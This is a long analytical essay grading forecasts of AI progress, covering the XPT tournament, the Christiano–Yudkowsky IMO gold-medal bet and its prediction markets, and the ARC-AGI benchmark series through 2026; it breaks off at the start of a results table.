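The superforecasters also expected slower AI progress than the experts on questions that didn't involve benchmarks. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports median forecasts of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts for the most anyone would spend on computation for a single AI experiment by the end of 2024. The two groups also forecast when a single AI system would pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which a judge tries to tell it from a human. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046.

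Hadshar collected the teams' written arguments on that question and others. One team attributed its disagreement mainly to how far back people looked. Members who forecast early dates extended the progress of the previous year or two, while the others considered about 75 years of AI research in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Ken Thompson had made the same argument from past failures about computer Go in 2012. It is a sound general warning, but those failed predictions were mostly about machines that match people at everything, whereas models had often beaten new benchmarks such as SuperGLUE within two years.

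Some participants saw the risk of underestimating AI progress. One team listed the "recent track record" of AI research in reaching milestones early as a reason for shorter timelines. Another wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". These warnings concerned more distant events, however, and it is unclear how far the teams applied them to the benchmark questions.

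A few well-informed people could account for much of the experts' lead on the benchmark questions if only a small number of AI experts answered them. The 80 experts were spread over several subjects, and many of the AI experts skipped some of the AI questions. Thirty AI experts answered the question about an AI catastrophe, but only nine answered the one about the date of advanced AI.

### Accuracy over all 38 questions

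By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those. The Forecasting Research Institute measured a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst of the tournament's groups, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

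The experts' lead on AI disappeared in the total partly because of questions about climate technology. Here both groups expected too much progress:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes a year | 0.60 million tonnes a year | 0.01 million tonnes a year |

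The superforecasters were closer on both climate questions, although their carbon capture forecast was still 32 times too high. Specialists expected faster progress than generalists in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. Two climate questions are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the AI experts may have done better because they were more optimistic about their own subject, not because they understood how benchmarks behave.

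The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

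The rules did well in large part because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. If a forecaster gives a rare event a 3% chance and it doesn't happen, their Brier score is 0.0009, while a rule that gives it no chance scores a perfect zero. Over many such questions, the rule comes out slightly ahead. If one of the events had happened, the rule would have received the worst possible score on that question.

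The institute's summary doesn't score the two rules on AI separately, but neither was an obvious fit for MATH. The no-change rule, applied in July 2022, would have forecast a record of 50.3% a year later, when it was actually 69.6%. The trend rule's forecast depends on whether Minerva is included. Without it, the line was almost flat and would have stayed near 7%. With it, the line would have passed the maximum of 100% about a year and a half later. A trend rule works well for a quantity with a long, steady history, which MATH didn't have.

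The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, but so far the Forecasting Research Institute has found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any of the major risks. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The median forecast was 1% among superforecasters and 9% among AI experts, though only five AI experts answered.

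## Bets on an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Earlier in 2022, two people who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance had published their own probabilities. A market opened on their disagreement, and its prices show how the odds changed until days before the result.

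### The contest and its medals

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had 630 contestants from 110 countries, according to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025). On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. Experts grade each solution from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. They grade the proof, so a contestant who finds the right number but can't prove it gets at most one point. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and problems 3 and 6 the hardest.

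Medals depend on rank, and about the top 8% of contestants get gold, so the cutoff score depends on how hard contestants found that year's problems. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and that it took five in the others. A program that can solve only certain kinds of problem might win gold one year and miss it the next without having changed.

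### Eight percent against sixteen

In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). The two had argued the previous November about whether AI progress would be smooth or would come in jumps that are hard to foresee, and had looked for an event on which their probabilities clearly differed. They chose the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance that this would happen by the 2025 contest below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, but neither staked any money.

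Christiano at first thought an AI gold medal was well over five years away, and he put the chance of one by the end of 2025 below 4%. He raised his forecast within a week, after reading through recent contests and their medal cutoffs and seeing how often four solutions had been enough for gold.

He thought a machine could solve most geometry problems, and many equations and inequalities, with fairly simple automation, and could probably solve the two easiest problems. In a lucky year that might be enough for gold, and AI developers would have four chances between 2022 and 2025. He thought machines couldn't solve the hard, unusual problems that need a new idea, especially in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He therefore kept the 4% for a harder event, that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in any of those contests. A bronze or silver medal wouldn't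 have surprised him. He gave that perhaps a 20% chance, though he said he hadn't thought about the number.

Yudkowsky based his forecast on less study of the problems. In the November exchange he guessed that automated theorem proving had a lot of unused potential and might need only one key idea to realize it, as computer Go had before AlphaGo. He also doubted that anyone could rule out an event more than about two years ahead. Someone who keeps saying "not in the next five years" is right at first but will still be saying it shortly before the event happens. At the time, Metaculus users gave AI about an 8% chance of winning the Grand Challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039, though that question also required the AI to be open source. Yudkowsky's probability was roughly double theirs.

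Several readers thought both men's estimates were too low. One estimated 30% by intuition. Another, who had won silver at the 2016 IMO and helped run a harder contest, considered each type of problem. He argued that a machine would solve two geometry problems and that the easiest combinatorics problem was more likely than not to be solvable by 2024, so gold would then require only one or two more problems of medium difficulty. He concluded that gold was far more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, and that Christiano's estimates of 8% and 4% were much too close together.

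### Why the bet was worth one bit

Christiano measured the stakes by the difference between the two log scores. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

which he rounded to an eighth of a bit. In terms of trust, somebody who had given the two equal weight should favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 after a gold medal, and Christiano by about 1.1 to 1 without one. The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so its absence would have surprised neither.

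The calculation uses 16%, although Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%. Christiano invited him to name a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit for a win. After emailing him, Christiano took the forecast to be exactly 16%.

Few people could have expected such a bet to settle much. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right. His average gain would then have been

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits,

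so he would have needed about twenty bets like this one to gain a single bit on average. He got the whole bit at once because the less likely outcome happened.

### The odds up to the silver medal of 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a series of median crowd forecasts for the date of the first AI gold medal.

| Date of forecast | Median date for gold | Years too late |
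|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 18 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 4 |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 3 |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 1 |

The median forecast moved 14 years closer between July 2021 and July 2022. Google published Minerva's score on MATH at the very end of that period, so the score can't explain the whole shift. OpenAI had announced in February 2022 that its theorem prover had solved two IMO problems, and that announcement prompted Christiano to publish.

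The market on the bet opened on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mostly with play money. One early trader reported pushing the price from 58% down to 40%, which he considered a bargain, but complained that his stake would be tied up for almost four years. That long wait is a good reason to give the early price little weight. Still, 40% was well above both of the forecasts the market was about.

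In July 2024 DeepMind announced that two of its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, enough for a silver medal.

1. People translated the problems by hand into a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
2. AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, searched for proofs of the algebra and number theory problems. When a problem asked for a number, it had to find the number as well. According to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had evaluated the solutions, it generated several hundred guesses, eliminated most with simple counterexamples, and worked on the few that were left.
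3. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program with its own formal language, solved the geometry problem.

According to DeepMind's account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Human contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, so the result wouldn't have won the bet even with a higher score.

Otherwise the result was close to what Christiano had described. The systems solved the geometry, algebra and number theory problems but neither of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which very few contestants managed, but only by applying the condition in the question over and over in a long case-by-case analysis. Christiano's rule for naming the hardest problem normally picked problem 6, but it picked problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024. AlphaProof didn't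 solve problem 3.

### The odds in the last year

On the day of DeepMind's announcement, a commenter on the news put the market price for gold by 2025 at 69%. The table shows prices from then on in two Manifold markets, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which was on the bet, and *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which covered only the 2025 contest. Dates marked "by" are the latest on which the price can have applied.

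| Forecast | Date | Chance of gold | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | −3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | −2.6 bits |
| Market on the bet, after one trader's sale | February 2022 | 40% | −1.3 bits |
| Market price quoted on the day of the silver result | 25 July 2024 | 69% | −0.5 bits |
| Market on the 2025 contest | By 20 September 2024 | 65% | −0.6 bits |
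| Market on the 2025 contest | By 31 January 2025 | 77% | −0.4 bits |
| Market on the 2025 contest | By 3 April 2025 | 43% | −1.2 bits |
| Market on the bet | By 24 May 2025 | 82% | −0.3 bits |
| Market on the bet | By 12 July 2025 | 45% | −1.2 bits |
| Market price recalled after the result | Days before 19 July 2025 | 26% | −1.9 bits |

Traders were more accurate six months before the contest than in the week it took place. A participant in the discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) recalled that the price had been around 85% before falling over the year. The 82% in the table may predate that fall. The price dropped in spring after the US national olympiad in March. The olympiad's problems resemble the IMO's, and no available model did well on them at first.

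The last drop in price came after the contest on 15 and 16 July. The website MathArena had public models attempt the new problems, and the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 31%, or 13 points out of 42. xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%. A commenter who had followed the market said that the price was about 50% a week before the result and fell to about 26%, partly because there were no reports that any company was trying. Another commenter remembered a price of about 40% just before the announcement. The final price is therefore uncertain, but both figures are far below the winter's.

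Traders disagreed afterwards about whether this was a mistake. The price had to reflect the chance that a company would not enter or would not publish, as well as the chance that its model would fall short, and the companies had said little. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, companies that cooperated with the IMO agreed on 16 July to hold back their results until 28 July or later. Their silence was therefore weaker evidence of failure than it seemed, since they had an incentive to say nothing whether or not they had won gold.

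OpenAI had not joined that agreement and announced its result on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony. Google announced its result on Monday. The price on the bet jumped to 93% after OpenAI's news, and the market later resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

### A language model, where people had expected a theorem prover

Google's and OpenAI's models both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, scoring 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. They read the official questions and wrote ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limits, without internet access or other tools. Google's result was better verified, because the IMO's coordinators marked it and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs and counted only scores on which all three agreed.

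Writing proofs was difficult for reasoning models because developers had trained them mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. The method works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a whole number but not with a written proof. OpenAI said it had found ways to train on tasks that are hard to verify, and that its model thought for hours. Google trained its model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, on proofs and had it pursue several lines of thought in parallel. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

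Neither company published enough to show how much of its result came from new techniques and how much from scaling, which includes spending hours on parallel attempts. MathArena's results suggest that scaling mattered a great deal. It had public models write 32 solutions for each recorded attempt and choose the best, and reported that this raised scores significantly. The mathematician Terence Tao made a related point about fairness, noting that a student who might not reliably reach bronze could reach gold with more time, a team working in parallel, or a leader who picks which answers to hand in. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance.

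Many forecasts didn't specify what kind of AI system would win gold, so it didn't affect their accuracy that a language model did. Most of those that did specify expected the wrong kind. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wrote down his probabilities just before the contest.

| Burnham's forecast | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold, if Google releases a result for it | 70% | Google entered a language model instead |
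| At least one language model solves three problems, for bronze or silver | 60% | Two solved five |
| A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% | Both solved problem 3 |

The last forecast scores −4.3 bits. Burnham admitted that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon, but was otherwise happy with his predictions, because problem 3 was unusually easy. More than 15% of the contestants solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in ten years.

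Burnham develops this argument in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, August 2025). Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal".

| Problem in 2025 | Subject | Chen's rating | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
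| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that Chen rated 25 or lower. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. Burnham concluded that the models had become more reliable, since they had one submission each and made no logical errors, but hadn't shown a new ability. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, so nobody could tell how good the models were in that range. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40.

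The easy problems helped the models, though perhaps less than the ratings suggest. With harder problems, the models might have solved only four, but fewer contestants would have solved five, so the cutoff might also have dropped. Burnham's argument is a better reason to doubt that the gold medal showed a sudden leap in ability than it is a defense of the low probabilities, because Christiano had already allowed for a lucky year when he raised his forecast to 8%.

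TheBayesian (2025), in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, made a similar distinction. This forecaster wasn't surprised that DeepMind won gold on such easy problems, and thought its 2024 systems might have done so too, but was surprised that a general reasoning model could. Aristotle, a formal system from the company Harmonic, solved the same five problems, so the older approach that Christiano and Burnham had in mind was also good enough for gold by 2025.

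Someone replying to TheBayesian tried to show that the result could have been predicted from the trend. OpenAI's model o3 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 20 minutes with 80% reliability. Nine months of progress, or about three doublings, would raise that to 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes that IMO contestants have per problem. Another reader objected that OpenAI had built o3 many months before releasing it, which would change the number of doublings. The calculation was made after the event, and nobody in the discussion pointed to a forecast that had used the same method before July.

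### What the forecasters said they learned

In 2022, Christiano had described how a gold medal would change his mind. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to extremely powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. A win for Yudkowsky would also be evidence that Christiano's ranges were too narrow in general. But he would change his mind less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened. His separate 4% forecast held up.

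Shortly before the 2025 contest, with the bet still open, Christiano explained on Manifold why he thought his forecast had been wrong. Public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had also overestimated the difficulty at first, which he called a classic error about tasks in one's own field, as he had once competed in the IMO. Yudkowsky had also chosen the question on which he most disagreed with Christiano, so it was likely to be one of Christiano's worst forecasts. Christiano thought that this bias and a wish to be consistent had kept his final number down, but that the speed of progress mattered more.

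Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had been a doctoral student of Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021, Steinhardt asked him to forecast the best score on MATH in July 2025. Wei said 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Noam Brown, his colleague at OpenAI, wrote that the gold medal had surprised even many researchers there. Mikhail Samin, who in 2023 had bet that gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely, said the markets' probabilities had been far too low, especially in the final year.

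Critics questioned how much the bet could show from the day Christiano published it. Christiano himself noted that it tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate and little investment, so it was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded fields. One reader argued that even Christiano's 2-to-1 update was much too strong, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and proposed a factor of 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did. Another commenter pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of thought on each side, which is only loose evidence about whose picture of AI is correct. Christiano largely agreed, wrote that neither of them had particularly careful views, and moved his 2-to-1 rule into a footnote.

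Yudkowsky pointed out in 2022 that the Olympiad was only half of the comparison, because he had also named events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included the world economy doubling within four years before advanced AI ended the world, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. None of these could be settled as quickly as a mathematics contest. By July 2025, one reader of the original post said they had lost track of what the disagreement had been about.

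## Expectations for the ARC puzzles, 2024 to 2026

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of small visual puzzles the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Most people find them easy, but in 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved only 5% of them. In June of that year Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, which offered $500,000 to the first team whose program scored 85%. The organisers have since added two harder sets, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and the original is now called ARC-AGI-1.

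The Olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky allowed any kind of AI. The ARC Prize is stricter, because entrants must publish their programs and run them offline on modest hardware, which rules out commercial models. Much of the betting on ARC was about the prize, so a forecaster could win a bet and still badly misjudge what AI could do.

### What an ARC task looks like

Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, then a new input grid. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the missing output. Here is a small made-up task, in which each digit stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell.

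| Example 1: input | Example 1: output | Example 2: input | Example 2: output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 | 7 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 4 0 | 0 0 0 | 7 0 0 |
| 0 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 4 3 | 0 0 6 |

The coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the answer has 7 0 6 in the bottom row and 7 0 0 above it. Neither example has two coloured cells in the same column, but anyone who knows that solid things pile up can guess that the two 7s stack.

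In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, Patel interviewed both men for his podcast on 11 June 2024, the day the prize opened. Chollet said that ARC requires only what he calls core knowledge, meaning the grasp of objects, counting, symmetry and simple physics that a four-year-old already has. Every puzzle is meant to be new, so a solver can't look up the answer. Chollet thinks of a language model as a huge store of small programs that solves familiar kinds of problems by retrieving the right program and applying it. In his view, this is enough to pass a school mathematics test but not to solve a puzzle unlike anything in the model's training data.

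He admitted that the set had flaws. Some tasks resembled each other, and others might closely resemble tasks online. The public tasks were also on GitHub, whose contents language models train on, so a model might score well on them from memory. The organisers therefore keep a private set for the prize contest and a semi-private one for testing commercial models.

### What people expected in June 2024

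Patel asked whether a language model might score 80% within a year. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" but wouldn't rule it out, and would want to know how the model had done it. He would still consider training on millions of similar puzzles to be memorising. He gave no probability. If "pretty skeptical" meant a 10% chance, his log-score penalty if a model reached 80% in time would be 3.3 bits. If it meant 20%, the penalty would be 2.3 bits.

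Knoop didn't expect anyone to win the $500,000 prize that year, and he thought ARC would probably take "years to solve". He had been surprised by how little ARC scores had improved in four years, even though language models had already mastered tests such as MMLU.

Patel asked why ARC should be different from MATH and MMLU, where scores had crept up and then shot up. Chollet called it an empirical question. Patel also said that friends who were optimistic about language models expected developers to add deliberate reasoning soon through reinforcement learning, which they saw as fairly straightforward work for "the next couple of years". Chollet disagreed, saying that reasoning was the hard part and scaling up the memory was the easy part. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the way to general intelligence, and thought OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years by drawing everyone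 into them and ending open publication.

Two of Patel's friends, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and a colleague, had stayed up the night before trying the puzzles with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. By their own account, they got 25% on the public tasks. They gave the model solved puzzles with the reasoning written out and had it write a Python program to produce each answer. Patel recalled their reaction as "of course LLMs [large language models] can solve this". The remark included no date or probability. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, an account by a later competitor, reports that Greenblatt scored a record 43% on the leaderboard that admits commercial models.

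The best contest program at the time, by Jack Cole, was another public hint that a better method was close. It scored 35% with a language model of only 240 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3. Cole had trained the model on millions of generated puzzles and then trained it a little more on each test puzzle as it came up. Chollet said that without this last step such a model scored 1% or 2%. Nobody had yet tried training a model during the test at the scale of a large company.

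### A price of 49%, four days before o3

On 16 December 2024, traders on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* put the chance at 49%. One trader who expected a win said his view was mostly "vibes". He argued that the tasks seemed easy, companies were spending hundreds of billions on AI, and beating the test would bring prestige. Another answered that the best score was only about 30%. A third cited new research in which a model that kept training during the test, combined with program-writing methods, had reached 61.9% on the public tasks.

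Traders also pointed out that the prize excluded closed models, though somebody might use one to train an open model. Greenblatt had opened a separate market on when any system, open or closed, would reach 85% on the public tasks, which was a better question for anyone who wanted to know what AI could do.

On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private set at two levels of computation and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize has since recalculated the costs of the tests at later list prices.

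| | Attempts per task | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computation | 6 | $26 | 75.7% |
| About 172 times as much | 1,024 | $4,560 | 87.5% |

o3's second score passed the 85% line four days after traders put the chance of a prize at 49%. It was ineligible for the prize because o3 was a closed model and the run cost $456,000. Paying a person to solve an ARC task costs about $5.

Chollet responded, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024). In June he had said he would change his mind about language models if he saw them adapt to tasks new to them, and he now accepted that o3 did. He didn't consider o3 artificial general intelligence (AGI), since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

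### How o3 worked, and how big the jump was

OpenAI hasn't explained o3 in detail, so ARC Prize's account of it is partly a guess. On that account, o3 searches during the test.

1. The model writes out many possible chains of reasoning, each a set of instructions in plain language for solving the puzzle.
2. A second model probably judges which chains look promising, so that the search can drop the others and backtrack.
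3. The model carries out the instructions it has settled on and produces the output grid.

o3's method is close to what Chollet had said in June would be needed, a search over possible programs guided by a neural network. He had expected the programs to be computer code, which a machine can check by running it on the example pairs. o3's programs are in English, so another model has to judge them and may be wrong. He had also expected the search to be the main structure, whereas OpenAI built it on top of a language model. He misjudged how soon a company would combine program search with a neural network.

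ARC Prize argues that the jump came from a change in method, since no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to these scores. Its own figures support this. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024, a little over seven doublings, added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 per doubling, whereas even the 6-attempt version scored 70 points above GPT-4o. But that version still used 33.5 million tokens (word fragments) on 100 small puzzles, and OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public training tasks. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

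The size of the jump depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's earlier models had gone from 0% to 5% in four years, or 1.25 points a year. The cheap version of o3 scored 70.7 points higher, about 57 years of progress at that rate and a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. But GPT-4o's 5% was never the record. Cole's program had scored 35% and Greenblatt's 43%, and by December a large combination of contest entries scored 81% on the private set, higher than the cheap version of o3. The best scores among programs of every kind had climbed all year, so the rise was sudden only for general language models.

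This also matters for grading Chollet's June forecast. o3 passed 80% six months into the year his forecast covered, so on a plain reading he was wrong. But the o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 53% at its medium setting and mostly failed to return answers at its high setting. A forecast about publicly available models would have looked much better.

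### ARC-AGI-2: the same gap again

In the same December post, ARC Prize said early tests suggested that its next set might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored about 3% on that set, ARC-AGI-2, in April 2025, well below the 30% forecast. The forecast for people is harder to judge, because the average person in the organisers' tests scored 60%, though each task was solved by at least two people.

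Traders again bet mainly on the prize. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* covered only the contest's top-score award, which required an open program that used no more than about $50 of computation. Early on, a trader asked whether an AI company reaching 50% under other conditions would count, and was told it would not. Not everyone distinguished the prize score from companies' results. Another trader later admitted losing money on a related market, which had risen above 50% before OpenAI released GPT-5 and fell when the model disappointed.

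By 13 September 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of a 50% prize score at 16%, according to a copy of the site's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* page that lists related questions. The same list shows a 9% chance of the original grand prize, for the 2024 puzzles, being won, down from 49% nine months earlier. Both low forecasts were sound, and the 50% question resolved to no on 5 December.

Commercial models then made a jump on ARC-AGI-2 like the one o3 had made on the first set. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, level with the best earlier results. Fifteen months earlier, o3 had scored 3%.

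The table sets each forecast against two outcomes, what happened under the prize rules and what the best model of any kind achieved.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Under the prize rules | Any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | June 2024 | Doubts a language model will reach 80% in a year | Not what he was asked | 87.5% in six months |
| Knoop | June 2024 | No grand prize in 2024; years to solve | Right | 85% passed in six months |
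| Greenblatt | June 2024 | "Of course" language models can solve it | Not what he claimed | Right, but he gave no date |
| Manifold | 16 December 2024 | 49% for the grand prize by end of 2025 | No, −1.0 bits | 85% passed four days later |
| ARC Prize | December 2024 | o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | Not a prize question | About 3% |
| Manifold | 13 September 2025 | 9% for the same grand prize | No, −0.1 bits | Already passed |
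| Manifold | 13 September 2025 | 16% for a prize score of 50% on ARC-AGI-2 | No, −0.3 bits | About 90% by July 2026 |

The 49% price was too high as a forecast of whether the prize would be won and too low as a forecast of what AI could do. Either way, it scores about one bit, the same as a coin toss. It shouldn't be read as the traders' view of AI progress, since they knew that closed models didn't count, but a reader who saw only the headline number could easily have taken it that way.

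In the June 2024 interview, Knoop also treated two forecasts as one: when a program would first succeed at any price, and how long it would then take for an open program to do as well cheaply. He was right that nobody would win the prize in 2024, and nobody won in 2025 either, when the best entry on the harder set scored below 50%. His reason was that ARC needed new ideas and that new ideas take time. The idea arrived in about six months, but it took longer to get the same performance from a program that anyone may copy and that runs for a few cents a puzzle.

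### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved every game, while the best of the leading models at launch in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

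The rule behind that number makes low scores look lower than they would on the earlier sets. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The organisers planned to stop a run at about that point to save money. A score of 0.37% therefore means that the models weren't finishing most levels at all.

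Squaring the ratio of human to model actions also makes later progress look sudden. A model that finishes every level but takes three times as many actions as the human scores 11%. A successor that takes half as many actions as that model scores 44%. Scores barely move until models can finish the games and then rise very fast, so a forecaster who drew a line through the early scores could easily miss the rise.

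The organisers' statements at the launch were mostly about method. They refused to count results from a custom harness, the software that connects the model to the game and can also supply strategies. A test with Duke University showed why. With a hand-made harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. But the organisers expected the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning. They gave no date for this, and it had largely happened within six months.

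### From 0.4% to 62.7% in six months

| Model | Date | Score with the organisers' own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | About April 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |

Midway through this climb, the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score of 7.8% both scandalously bad and scandalously good. He added that if one extended the line "the way the AI guys like to do", models would saturate the test by the end of the year. His half-joking forecast turned out to be close.

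A forecaster extrapolating from the last two scores had to choose between linear and exponential growth. The score rose by 7.4 points, or 18-fold, in the three months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Linear growth at that rate would have given about 12% or 13% in early September and reached 100% in about three more years. Exponential growth at that rate would have reached 100% in under three months. Astra's 62.7% was much closer to the exponential forecast. A forecaster who chose exponential growth needed some reason beyond these two scores, such as the scoring rule or earlier progress on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

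Some of the rise may reflect practice at this kind of puzzle, though ARC Prize credits better reasoning. Chollet raised this possibility in 2024, when he said that training on enough similar puzzles could beat ARC without the ability it was meant to test. Claude Opus 5 was the first record-holder built after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar games without using the real ones, though Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well where the game used common mechanics, but worse than the older model where the rules combined in a less familiar way.

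### Which score counts

On 29 July OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The organisers' harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises old parts of a long session instead of cutting them off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with these two settings. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, so OpenAI's "tripled" probably refers to a different comparison.

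Chollet accepted much of the argument. He still ruled out harnesses written for this test or containing knowledge of its format, but he did not object to general settings that every customer can use, provided the developer reports them along with the cost.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published two results for it, one from each of two test setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

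| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
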